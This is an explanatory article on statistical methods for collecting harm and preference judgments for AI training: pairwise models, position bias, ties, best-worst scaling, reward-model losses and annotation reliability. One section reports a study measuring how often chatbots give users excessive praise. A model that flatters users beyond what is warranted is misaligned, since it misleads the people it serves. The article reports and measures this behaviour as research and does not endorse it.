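If the three invented annotators choose in line with their earlier ratings, they give these replies when asked which answer is more harmful.

| Pair | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | B | A |
| A or C | C | C | A |
| B or C | C | C | B |
| A or D | D | D | D |
| B or D | D | D | D |
| C or D | D | D | D |

P and Q answer all six pairs alike, and R differs from them on three.

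Everyone chose D every time, so raising D's score always makes the observed choices more probable, and the model's best estimate of that score is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once. Real data can come close to violating this condition. Trynes (1993) had 78 students and soldiers in New Zealand compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession, and needed a special scaling method because so many of the 45 pairs had extreme majorities. Analysts often add a mild penalty on extreme scores to keep the estimates finite. The penalty then largely determines how far D lies above the rest, which is awkward in safety work, where the undisputed worst answers matter most.

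### The zero point and the unit

Pairwise choices don't fix a zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Thurstone set zero at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious, but their choices don't show that vagrancy is harmless or that the next offence up is unacceptable. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't determine how answers to different prompts compare, because a developer could add a different constant for each prompt without contradicting any annotator.

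The unit is arbitrary too. The derivation fixed the size of the errors, but some annotators are steadier than others. A fuller version of the formula is

P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(x_i − x_j))),

where λ, the scale factor, is larger when the errors are smaller. The data determine only the product of λ and the gap. A 73 percent majority fits a gap of 1 with λ = 1 and a gap of 2 with λ = 0.5 equally well. Choice modelling, the field that infers people's values from their choices, knows this as the scale-factor problem.

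Differences in how consistently raters choose (λ) matter most when someone compares scores from different groups. Suppose specialists (λ = 2) and hurried volunteers (λ = 0.5) all see a difference in harm of 1 between two answers. The specialists pick the more harmful answer 88 percent of the time and the volunteers 62 percent. The groups differ only in consistency, but a developer who fits the standard formula (λ = 1) to each group gets differences of 2 and 0.5, and may conclude that specialists see four times as much difference in harm.

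Economists often avoid this problem by dividing every estimate by the estimate for price, which cancels λ. Comparisons of harm don't include a price, but a developer could express each gap in harm between two answers as a multiple of the gap between two fixed reference answers. As with the vignettes, this works only if everyone perceives the reference answers the same way.

Even that fails if λ varies from item to item. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined three handwriting samples, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but 71 percent of judges prefer B to A and 71 percent prefer C to B, because they are less certain about C. Similarly, a long chemistry answer is probably harder to judge than a crude insult. If annotators can't tell how dangerous the chemistry is, the distance estimated from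 their votes between that answer and others will be too small.

When a developer pools votes from many people, the "error" also includes their disagreements with each other. Thurstone called pooling a "weak point" in the study of offences, and in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he considered it safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way". The 2-to-1 vote on A and B could come from three people who all waver, or from two who are sure of one answer and one who is sure of the other. The formula gives a gap of 0.69 in both cases, so it can hide separate groups of annotators. Asking the same people about the same pair again would help tell the two cases apart.

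### Asking only some of the pairs

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of questions. Four items make 6 pairs, 150 make 11,175 and 1,000 make 499,500.

With the model, annotators can skip most pairs. If they have compared i with j and j with k, adding the two gaps gives an estimate of the gap between i and k. In a sparse design, annotators compare a random selection of pairs that links all the items. If each of 1,000 answers appears in 20 comparisons, this takes 10,000 comparisons, or 2 percent of all possible pairs. The painting experts also compared only about half of the possible pairs. But if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the comparisons form a separate group for each prompt, and only the reward model's generalisation connects scores across groups.

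Adaptive designs use earlier replies to choose the next question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one given answer wins. This product is 0.25 when the two answers have equal scores and less than 0.05 when their scores differ by 3, so one even comparison gives more information than five such lopsided ones. An adaptive design therefore moves quickly to pairs with similar scores. Sorting algorithms also use earlier results to choose the next comparison, and could order 1,000 answers in fewer than 10,000 comparisons if annotators never contradicted themselves or each other.

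A milder version influences which pairs are compared without aiming for closely matched ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The site picks the models and changes how likely each is to appear as developers add and retire models.

However, small habits such as favouring the first answer influence raters' choices most when the two answers seem about equally harmful.

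### Position bias

In the formula, position bias is a constant, b, added to the severity gap when i comes first. If b is 0.4, an annotator picks the first of two equally harmful answers about 60 percent of the time.

People may not strongly favour the first or second answer on average. In the general preference data in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where answers were placed in random order, people chose the second one almost exactly half the time. But the average could also be near half if some people favoured the first answer and others the second, and the painting experts all leaned towards painting A.

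AI judges, which many developers now use alongside people or instead of them, show clearer biases. All three judges in the same paper favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60 percent of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, favoured the first. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose the first answer both times in 15.0 percent of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2 percent. The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the task, so no single correction will work for all of them.

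Random order stops position bias from favouring a particular answer, but it doesn't recover the information lost to that bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which AI judges, most of them now old, saw the same pairs in both orders. The share of choices that depended on order ranged from 8 to 84 percent, with a median of 40 percent. Suppose order decides 40 percent of choices and the judge picks i in 90 percent of the others. With random order, i wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74 percent of the time. The estimated gap is then 1.05, less than half the 2.20 we would get from the content-based choices alone. Showing each pair in both orders reveals which choices depend on order, but it doubles the number of questions.

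### Ties and forced answers

A "tie" button lets annotators avoid a meaningless choice, but they differ in how readily they use it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. In the Rao-Kupper version, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold, α, so that

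P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_i − x_j − α))),

and a tie takes whatever probability the two possible wins leave over. With α = log 3, or about 1.10, two equally harmful answers tie half the time. The Davidson version instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two wins.

The threshold α works like a cutpoint on a rating scale, except that it applies to a difference, so offering a tie option makes the results depend on response style again. The painting experts differed widely in how often they declared ties, and AI judges can be much more extreme. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people chose "tie" less often than they chose either argument, but the small model Mistral-7B chose it in up to 92 percent of comparisons when asked to reason first.

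It isn't always clear what a tie means, either. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes, of which 30 to 40 percent were ties. Ties were 37 percent more likely on very easy questions, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar overall ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 percent. A tie in harm data could similarly reflect the prompt. Any two models will probably give harmless answers to an innocent request, so a tie there is little evidence of how they compare on dangerous ones. Arena has a separate button for "both are bad", which at least distinguishes two good answers from two poor ones.

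Developers often discard ties before training. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, for which Meta used only preference pairs with a clear winner. In their own experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model, adding near-ties as ordinary wins made translations and summaries worse, which may explain the practice. Adding them as ties under either extended model did not have this effect. Discarding ties also loses evidence that two answers are about equally good or equally harmful.

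The alternative is to force a choice, as Thurstone did. Lambert notes that the eight-point preference scale in early RLHF work also forced one, because a scale with an even number of points has no midpoint. If many annotators guess at random, their votes split evenly and the estimated gap is correctly near zero. If only one annotator sees each pair, as can happen in large datasets, a guess looks the same as a firm judgement.

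### Circular preferences

One score per answer cannot represent every pattern of choices. For example, an annotator might compare two answers on how easily someone could use them, how many people they could hurt and how lasting the damage would be, then pick the one that is worse on at least two of the three. With three answers, this rule can lead the annotator to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle.

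| Answer | Ease of use | Reach | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An annotator can apply a sensible rule perfectly and still judge answer X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three answers the same score, so it assigns each of the annotator's choices a 50% chance.

Choices can violate the model's assumptions even when they aren't circular. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, for any three answers, the score gap between the highest and lowest must equal the sum of the other two gaps. In the invented example, majorities of 2 to 1 put C above B, B above A and C above A. The first two votes imply gaps of 0.69 each, so C should lie 1.39 above A, which corresponds to a majority of 4 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. Fitting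 the model to these three answers alone gives gaps of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.94. These put the answers in the right order, but none of the predicted majorities matches the votes.

Three annotators are too few to rule out chance, but the mismatch would remain if 3,000 people voted in the same proportions. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger neural network cannot remove it, because the limit comes from giving each answer a single score. To measure how often judgments of harm produce this mismatch, a developer would need comparisons that form closed loops, such as all three pairs from a set of three answers. A sparse random design contains few of these loops unless someone includes them on purpose.

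## Best-worst choices

If an annotator picks the most and the least harmful of three answers, the third must lie between them, so one reply gives the developer three comparisons, while a pairwise question gives only one. But because the reply always ranks the answers, a single set can't reveal a circular preference like the one among X, Y and Z.

Jordan Louviere, a specialist in choice modelling, invented the best-worst format in 1987 at the University of Alberta. According to Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015) in *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of their textbook, he wanted to know what researchers could learn by asking people for the worst option in a set as well as the best. He tried the task on a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, and told her he did not know how it worked. In 1992 he and Adam Finn published an application to public opinion about food safety. They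 found that food safety was a minor public concern, which helped to avert a publicly funded advertising campaign to reassure people. Reviewers at marketing journals rejected the papers that Louviere and others wrote about the method later in the 1990s.

The formal theory came from Louviere's work with the psychologist A. A. J. Marley, who had proposed a model of "superior" and "inferior" choices in 1968. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) describes three overlapping classes of models for how people might choose the best and worst options. The 2015 textbook distinguishes three kinds of task, in which people choose among whole objects, among the features of one object, or among several objects that differ in listed features. Judging the harm of model answers is a task of the first kind, called the object case.

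When annotators pick the most and least harmful of n items, they rank the most harmful one above the n − 1 others and the least harmful one below the n − 2 in the middle. One answer therefore gives the order of 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Items in the set | Pairs | Pairs settled by one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 |

When annotators pick the best and worst of four items, only the order of the other two remains unknown. With larger sets, each response orders more pairs but a smaller share of all pairs, and annotators have more to read before choosing.

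### Building the sets

For a small collection, researchers usually use a balanced incomplete block design. In this design, all sets have the same size, every item appears equally often, and every pair of items appears together equally often. For example, 13 answers can be arranged in 13 sets of four so that each answer appears in four sets and each pair appears together once.

*An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) gives both a psychological and a statistical reason for this balance. If one item keeps appearing, people may decide the survey is about that item, and if the sets vary in size, they may think they are supposed to choose differently in the larger ones. Some designs also show each item in every position. The researchers have seen little effect of order in their own surveys, but shuffling the answers is an easy precaution.

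Full balance requires many more sets as the collection grows. With 1,000 answers, it would take 83,250 sets of four for every pair to appear together once. In *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, Mohammad and Kiritchenko describe a procedure that language researchers use to need fewer sets. They make 1.5 to 2 sets of four for every item, vary which items appear together, and have several people judge each set. For 1,000 answers, this means 1,500 to 2,000 sets, with each answer appearing in six to eight of them and alongside at most 24 of the 999 others. Mohammad and Kiritchenko found that scores from this procedure were more reproducible than average ratings when people judged how positive words and phrases were.

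### The counting score

The usual score for an item is

(times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / appearances.

An item's score runs from −1, if every annotator always picked it as least harmful, to +1, if they always picked it as most harmful.

Asking annotators to pick the least harmful answer in each set, as well as the most harmful, helps separate the items at the mild end. If annotators picked only the most harmful answer, they would almost never choose a polite refusal or a slightly careless piece of advice, so both would score close to zero. A developer who only cares about the worst failures may not need this distinction, and half of the annotators' choices will be about answers that were never a concern.

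Simple counts of best and worst choices can work about as well as elaborate models. Louviere and colleagues asked 420 Sydney residents which weekend trips they were most and least likely to take. The survey presented six destinations in ten sets of three, with each destination appearing five times in total and twice with every other one. When plotted against estimates from three regression models, the count scores fell almost on a straight line. They also explained 86 percent of the variation in how often people said they had visited each place in the past year. Six destinations are too few for a strong test of accuracy, and counting works best with perfectly balanced designs like this one.

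If the sets are not balanced, an answer's score depends on which other answers it appeared with. A mildly rude reply that appears only with refusals will score +1, the same as detailed instructions for making a weapon. Varying the sets makes such distortions less likely, and a fitted model can correct for them by accounting for which answers appeared together.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) point out in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* that an item scores zero if nobody picks it, or if people pick it equally often as best and as worst. In harm data, the first item would be unremarkable and the second highly controversial. A developer can tell them apart by keeping the best and worst counts as well as the difference between them.

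### One set of four, or four sets of three

Suppose P, Q and R see the four invented answers together. All three pick D as the most harmful. P and Q pick A as the least harmful, while R picks C. The table compares the resulting scores with two alternatives.

| Answer | Times most harmful | Times least harmful | Score from one set of four | Score from four sets of three | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
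| D | 3 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 4.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 3.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 2.67 |
| A | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.56 | 2.33 |

The single set ranks B as more harmful than C, but the mean ratings and two of the three annotators, P and Q, rank C as more harmful. P and Q's choices don't show this because neither annotator picked B or C as most or least harmful. The only evidence about the pair is R's choice of C as least harmful, which puts C below B. B scores zero because no annotator picked it.

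To fix this, the developer can show the four answers in every possible set of three: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. P and Q now pick C as the most harmful in ABC and B as the least harmful in BCD. Both choices rank C as more harmful than B. R still disagrees, but now has one of three votes on this pair, and the final order matches both the mean ratings and the majority votes. This method takes 12 replies, while the single set took three.

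A person may never pick some items as best or worst, even after several sets. Liang and colleagues had people judge ten life values, such as security and tradition, in 11 sets of five or six. Each value appeared six times, yet on average participants never picked 2.28 of the ten as either most or least important. Pooling answers from many people fills in some of these gaps, because people don't all leave the same items unpicked. Louviere and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the scores to draw conclusions about one person.

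They also suggest two remedies. One is to ask again about the items left after the first two choices. In a set of four, one extra question, about which of the two middle answers is more harmful, completes the order. The other is to use smaller sets. In a survey of 529 academics about the quality of marketing journals, the researchers built groups of nine journals and split each group into 12 sets of three, so that every pair from the nine appeared together once. Each academic judged the 12 sets from one group. Some groups had more respondents than others, so the researchers weighted the counts to compensate. Dividing by appearances serves the same purpose.

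### Two models of the choice

The counting score needs no theory of how people choose, but a random utility model can say how probable each reply is and estimate distances between items. In the maximum-difference model, or maxdiff, the probability of picking i as most harmful and j as least harmful is

P(i most, j least) = exp(v_i − v_j) / Σ exp(v_r − v_s),

where v is an item's severity and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items r and s in the set. A set of four has 12 such pairs. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008) give the formal definition in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*.

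The maximum-difference model is named after one account of how people might make best-worst choices. They compare the answers in every possible pair, with some error, and report the pair that seems to differ most in harmfulness. A simpler procedure leads to the same formula for the choice probabilities. An annotator could choose the most and the least harmful answer independently, and start again whenever both choices were the same answer.

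The sequential model assumes that people take the choices one at a time. If they start with the most harmful item, the probability is

P(i most, j least) = [exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_k)] × [exp(−v_j) / Σ exp(−v_k)],

where the first sum covers the whole set and the second leaves out i, because the annotator has already picked it. People who start at the other end need the mirror image of this formula, with j left out of the second step.

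The two models' predictions are often close. If A, B, C and D have severities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the maxdiff model gives a 45 percent chance that an annotator picks D as the most harmful and A as the least harmful. The sequential model gives 43 percent, whether the annotator picks the most or the least harmful first.

The maxdiff model also explains why counting works so well. Multiplying the probabilities of all the replies and taking the logarithm gives

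Under the maxdiff model, the log-likelihood of the raters' choices is Σ v_k × (times k was most harmful − times k was least harmful), minus a term that depends only on the severities and the sets shown. Here v_k is the severity of item k.

This formula depends on the replies only through the differences between the counts, so anyone who knows those differences and the sets can fit the model without seeing the individual replies. Marley and Louviere proved this property. The sequential model doesn't have it exactly, because its second sum depends on which item the annotator picked first.

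Both models share two limits with pairwise comparisons. They don't fix a zero point, so a developer can't tell from the replies whether P finds every answer more harmful than Q does. As Louviere, Flynn and Marley note, all, some or none of the options in a set may be acceptable, and finding out requires an anchor, such as an extra question. The unit is also arbitrary, and it differs from the Bradley-Terry unit. For a set of two, the maxdiff formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−2(v_i − v_j))), so a gap of 1 has the same effect as a Bradley-Terry gap of 2. A developer who combines scores from both formats has to rescale one set first.

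### How people actually choose

The main evidence favours the sequential account. Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, analysed a national survey about hair concerns. They concluded that best and worst choices come from different processes, although widely used models assume they come from the same one. People seemed to choose in two steps, often starting with the worst. Their later choices were also more consistent, with larger coefficients, which correspond to a larger λ in the pairwise model. Harm annotators may behave differently, since the most harmful answer is probably the one that stands out. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by asking the two questions in a fixed order.

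Researchers disagree on how much the process behind best and worst choices matters. According to Louviere, Flynn and Marley, it is largely irrelevant to conclusions about large numbers of people. Dyachenko and colleagues report that their sequential model led to different business recommendations from the usual ones. In the handbook chapter *Best-worst scaling*, Marley (2024) reviews data for and against the basic models. The choice of model will probably make little difference to a ranking of answers by harm. It matters more for the distances between answers, because a model that ignores the difference in consistency between the two choices can stretch one end of the scale relative to the other.

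The sequential model uses the standard form, exp(v) or exp(−v) divided by a sum, for the probabilities at both steps. Suppose instead that an annotator ranks the whole set once, with some random error, and takes both the best and worst items from that ranking. De Palma and Kilani (2023) prove in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* that the probabilities of these two choices can't both have the standard form unless every item is equally likely to be picked. The sequential model therefore fits an annotator who looks at the remaining answers afresh, and makes new errors, better than one who ranks them all once.

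De Palma and Kilani also report that most software packages offering a "MaxDiff" model calculate the sequential model instead, with the best item first. In the United States, many people also use "maxdiff" as a name for the whole format, so anyone comparing scores from two projects should check the formula as well as the label.

### Training a reward model

Best-worst choices are not a standard source of training data for reward models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists pairwise comparisons, ratings and rankings as ways to collect human feedback. But *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) mentions earlier work in which people picked the best answer from a group, and asking for the worst as well would be a small change.

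The reward model itself can stay the same, because it still gives each answer a single number, r. Only the loss changes. If an annotator picks i as the most harmful answer and j as the least harmful, the maxdiff version is

loss = −log[exp(r_j − r_i) / Σ exp(r_s − r_t)],

with the sum again over all ordered pairs of different answers in the set. The signs are again the reverse of those for severity. If the network starts by giving all four answers the same reward, it assigns each of the 12 possible replies the same probability, and the loss is log 12, or 2.48. Training then raises r_j and lowers r_i. It also affects the two answers the annotator didn't pick. If the network has given one of them a very high reward, it expected the annotator to pick that answer as the least harmful, so training pulls the reward down towards the middle of the set.

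Researchers can also split each reply into the pairwise comparisons it implies, a step Louviere and colleagues call expanding the data. P's reply to the set of four becomes five pairs: A is better than B, C and D, and B and C are better than D. Existing code for pairwise training can then use these pairs unchanged.

It would be a mistake for that code to treat the five pairs as separate judgements, because the annotator made only two choices. Five independent comparisons could come out in 32 ways, but a best-worst choice among four answers has only 12 possible results. If P misread D and wrongly picked it as the most harmful, that one error could make up to three of the pairs wrong. More generally, Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* that errors aren't independent when one person makes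 a series of evaluations.

Splitting a best-worst choice into pairs and treating them as independent judgements makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose four answers are equally harmful, so that annotators pick at random. The answer picked as most harmful wins all three of its pairs, the one picked as least harmful loses all three, and each of the others wins one and loses one. An answer's number of wins is therefore 1.5 above an even split, 1.5 below it, or exactly even, which gives a variance of 1.125. If the same number of pairs came from independent judgements, the variance would be 0.625. The evidence therefore looks 1.8 times as strong as it is, and the margins of error are about 25 percent too narrow. For sets of five, the evidence looks about 2.3 times as strong as it is.

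The split doesn't bias the scores in this example, but it makes them look more certain than they are. It can also lead a reward model to overfit, as happened with the overlapping pairs from OpenAI's rankings. A developer can apply the same remedy here by averaging the loss over the five pairs from each reply. To get accurate margins of error, the developer can repeatedly resample the data and refit the scores, keeping all the pairs from a reply together. If the same annotators judge many sets, resampling whole annotators is safer, because one person's replies may share quirks.

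### Grading praise in model answers

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used best-worst choices on text written by language models, though to measure praise rather than harm. The researchers wanted to know how often chatbots praise users more than they deserve, so they needed a measure of how strong a piece of praise is. Two of them first labelled 1,909 sentences by whether they contained praise and what it was for. They then took the sentences with praise in sets of four and picked the most and least intense in each set, for a total of 718 best-worst choices. Each sentence appeared in several sets, and the researchers scored it with the counting formula.

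The guidelines define intensity as the positive emphasis a model adds unprompted. "That answer is accurate" is weak praise, and calling an observation "brilliant and sophisticated" is strong praise. A mild compliment is weaker still if the user asked for an opinion. Annotators therefore had to consider the conversation as well as the words, much as a harm annotator has to consider the prompt.

The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and used them to test whether GPT-5.4 could grade praise on its own. In one set-up, the model's agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.446 when the prompt contained only instructions. It rose to 0.621 when the prompt also included seven example sentences from the annotated data, one for each level. A safety team could similarly score a few hundred answers with best-worst choices and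 use some of them as examples for an AI judge, which could then rate many more.

The converted scores don't mean the same thing as ratings, because they depend on which sentences were compared. If −1 becomes 1 and +1 becomes 7, a sentence that annotators never picked as strongest or weakest gets a 4, whether it is moderately strong or never appeared with anything weaker or stronger. The top score marks the strongest praise in this collection, and the same sentence would score lower in a collection with more extravagant flattery. Intensity also doesn't show whether praise is excessive, because that depends on the context. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements of 1,000 whole responses. Annotators saw who the user was and what they had written, and labelled the praise as warranted or excessive.

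## How reproducible the results of each format are

If a developer collected the same judgements again from other people, the severity scores should come out roughly the same. Researchers can use the existing annotations to estimate how similar the scores would be. They randomly split each item's annotations into two halves, compute scores from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. The average correlation over many splits is the split-half reliability. With a rank correlation, 1 means both halves put the items in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

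Scores combine many people, so researchers also measure agreement between annotators, which is how alike the individual replies are. Counting identical replies is misleading, because people who guess also match sometimes. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more than they would if their replies were shuffled. Kappa measures work similarly. Test-retest reliability is how often one person gives the same reply to the same question days or weeks later.

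Scores can be very reproducible even if annotators agree poorly. If two people's single ratings of the same items have a correlation of r, then two averages of k ratings each have an expected correlation of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.3, averages of ten ratings reach 0.81. A developer can therefore make the scores from almost any format more reproducible by paying for more annotations, and a fair comparison of formats has to hold the amount of annotation fixed.

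### Words and phrases

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used ratings and best-worst choices to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases that added a word such as "not", "might" or "very". In the rating task, 20 online workers scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst task, ten workers picked the most positive and the most negative term in each of 6,414 sets of four. Each task produced about 64,000 annotations, or 20 per term.

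Over 100 random splits, the average split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Reliability is hard to improve when it is already near 1, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 takes about 2.6 times as many ratings. The researchers also found that best-worst choices reached 0.95 with only 30 percent of the annotations that ratings needed. The advantage of best-worst choices was largest when the researchers used five or fewer annotations per term, as many projects do.

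It was also larger for some kinds of phrase than for others.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst reliability | Rating reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb ("very") | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb ("might") | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator ("not") | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

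The last row contains phrases such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt". Part of the drop in reliability is probably statistical, because correlations fall in any group of items with similar scores. But workers also disagreed more about how to rate these phrases, and the reliability of best-worst choices fell much less. This is the most relevant result for safety work, where many answers are borderline and hard to place on a scale, but it comes from only 83 phrases.

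Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had the same workers rate 180 terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37 percent of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes became more common as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not give the same workers any best-worst question twice, so the experiment does not show whether individuals are more consistent in that format.

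### Equal counts and equal effort

The experiment gave both formats the same number of annotations, but a best-worst annotation involves reading four terms and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that the mental effort differs but did not measure it. *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text* (2018) later used the time stamps from their data and found that a best-worst question took about twice as long as a rating. At that rate, with 30 percent as many annotations, best-worst choices would still be faster, taking about 60 percent of the time that ratings need. For tweets, the same paper found that a best-worst question took three to three and a half times as long as a rating. If the 30 percent figure also applied to tweets, best-worst choices would take 90 to 105 percent of the time that ratings need, so little or no time would be saved.

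The two-word phrases in the 2017 study are also much shorter than a chatbot's answers. People can take in four words at a glance, but they may struggle to keep four answers of several paragraphs each in mind. The workers also largely agreed about the words to begin with, since one worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.9 with the mean of everyone else's. Safety annotators often agree much less. Even so, the 2017 result has become a standard reason for using best-worst choices. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite it in explaining why they used the format to measure praise in model answers.

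### All three formats on the same tweets

*Annotating affective dimensions in user-generated content* (2021) compared ratings, pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices on 300 Dutch tweets, with 18 annotators in total. The annotators judged valence (how pleasant the emotion in a tweet is), arousal (how excited it is) and dominance (how much in control the writer seems). *Prospects for Dutch Emotion Detection* (De Bruyne, De Clercq and Hoste, 2021) reports the agreement among six annotators as Krippendorff's alpha.

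| Question | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons | Best-worst choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.564 | 0.580 | 0.709 |
| Arousal | 0.208 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| Dominance | 0.119 | 0.143 | 0.360 |

Best-worst choices produced the highest agreement on every question, and the gain over ratings was largest for dominance, the question on which people agreed least. This fits the results for difficult phrases in the 2017 experiment. Pairwise comparisons did only slightly better than ratings, which is surprising if comparing items helps mainly by removing response style, because both comparative formats remove it. Sets of four may work better than pairs because they usually contain at least one tweet that stands out, whereas a random pair may contain two similar tweets. Even with best-worst choices, the alpha for dominance is low.

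The test closest to AI safety is about hate speech. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) had online workers judge 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways. Workers said whether each tweet was hate speech, rated it on a five-point scale from positive to inciting hatred, and picked the most and least hateful tweets in sets of four. At least three people judged each item.

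The annotation platform gave each item a confidence score based on how much workers agreed and how trustworthy they had been in the past. About 70 percent of tweets got the highest score in the yes-or-no task, 40 percent in the best-worst task and 25 percent in the rating task. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable. Much of the apparent agreement in the yes-or-no task comes from having only two options, one of which is right for most tweets. The majority called about 16 percent of tweets hate speech. If three workers had each given that label to a random 16 percent of tweets, they would still have been unanimous on about 60 percent of them, mostly by saying "no".

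The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on each set of labels, after converting the ratings and best-worst scores to yes-or-no labels at several cutoffs. The highest F1 score, 0.644, came from best-worst data, compared with 0.627 for the original yes-or-no labels and 0.594 for the best version of the ratings. The researchers conclude that best-worst choices have the most potential as training material. But the cutoff that produced the highest score counted over 40 percent of tweets as hate speech, which makes the two classes more even and so changes the task. With the cutoff that came closest to the yes-or-no labels' share of hate speech, the best-worst classifier scored 0.601. Each classifier also had to predict labels from its own format, so a higher score may only mean that those labels were easier to predict.

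### Results without a best-worst advantage

Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, collected best-worst choices for 1,040 English words. They compared how well the resulting scores, existing ratings and numerical estimates predicted how quickly people recognise a word as a real one. Best-worst scores predicted this better for arousal, for how concrete a word is and for the age at which people learn it, whatever the amount of data.

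For valence, however, best-worst scores predicted recognition times better than ratings with one, two or four judgements per word, but had no advantage with eight, and ratings did better with 16. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured nearly the same property and found best-worst choices more reliable with ten judgements per term in each half. The two results are compatible, because more reproducible scores don't necessarily predict anything better. For age of learning, the advantage also depended on the measure. Best-worst scores explained 44 percent of the variation in recognition times and numerical estimates explained 35 percent, but neither was more accurate when the researchers checked both against evidence of when children actually learn the words.

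The best-worst scores for age of learning were also more closely related to word length. Hollis and Westbury could not tell whether this was a bias or a real pattern that the estimates had missed. Harm scores could have a similar problem. If annotators who compare four long answers look for swear words or a missing refusal, they may agree more than people who rate each answer carefully, and their scores would be more reproducible but worse at measuring harm.

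Pairwise comparisons are not always more reproducible than ratings. Wood, McCrae and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of emotion annotation schemes and a new annotated data set*, collected both kinds of judgment on about 2,000 English tweets. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was higher for ratings on valence (0.63 against 0.52) and arousal (0.49 against 0.45), but higher for comparisons on dominance (0.43 against 0.37) and surprise (0.40 against 0.23). The researchers had no firm explanation for the advantage of ratings, but suggested that judging two texts at once may be harder.

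They then converted each person's ratings into implied comparisons and recalculated alpha. It rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on valence, and it also rose on the other three questions. The conversion removes differences in level, such as the one between P and Q in the invented example, so response style had probably caused some of the disagreement. The size of this effect is uncertain because the measure of disagreement also changed. On valence and arousal, people also agreed more on the implied comparisons than on the direct ones. A developer who already has several people's ratings of the same items can try this conversion without asking new questions.

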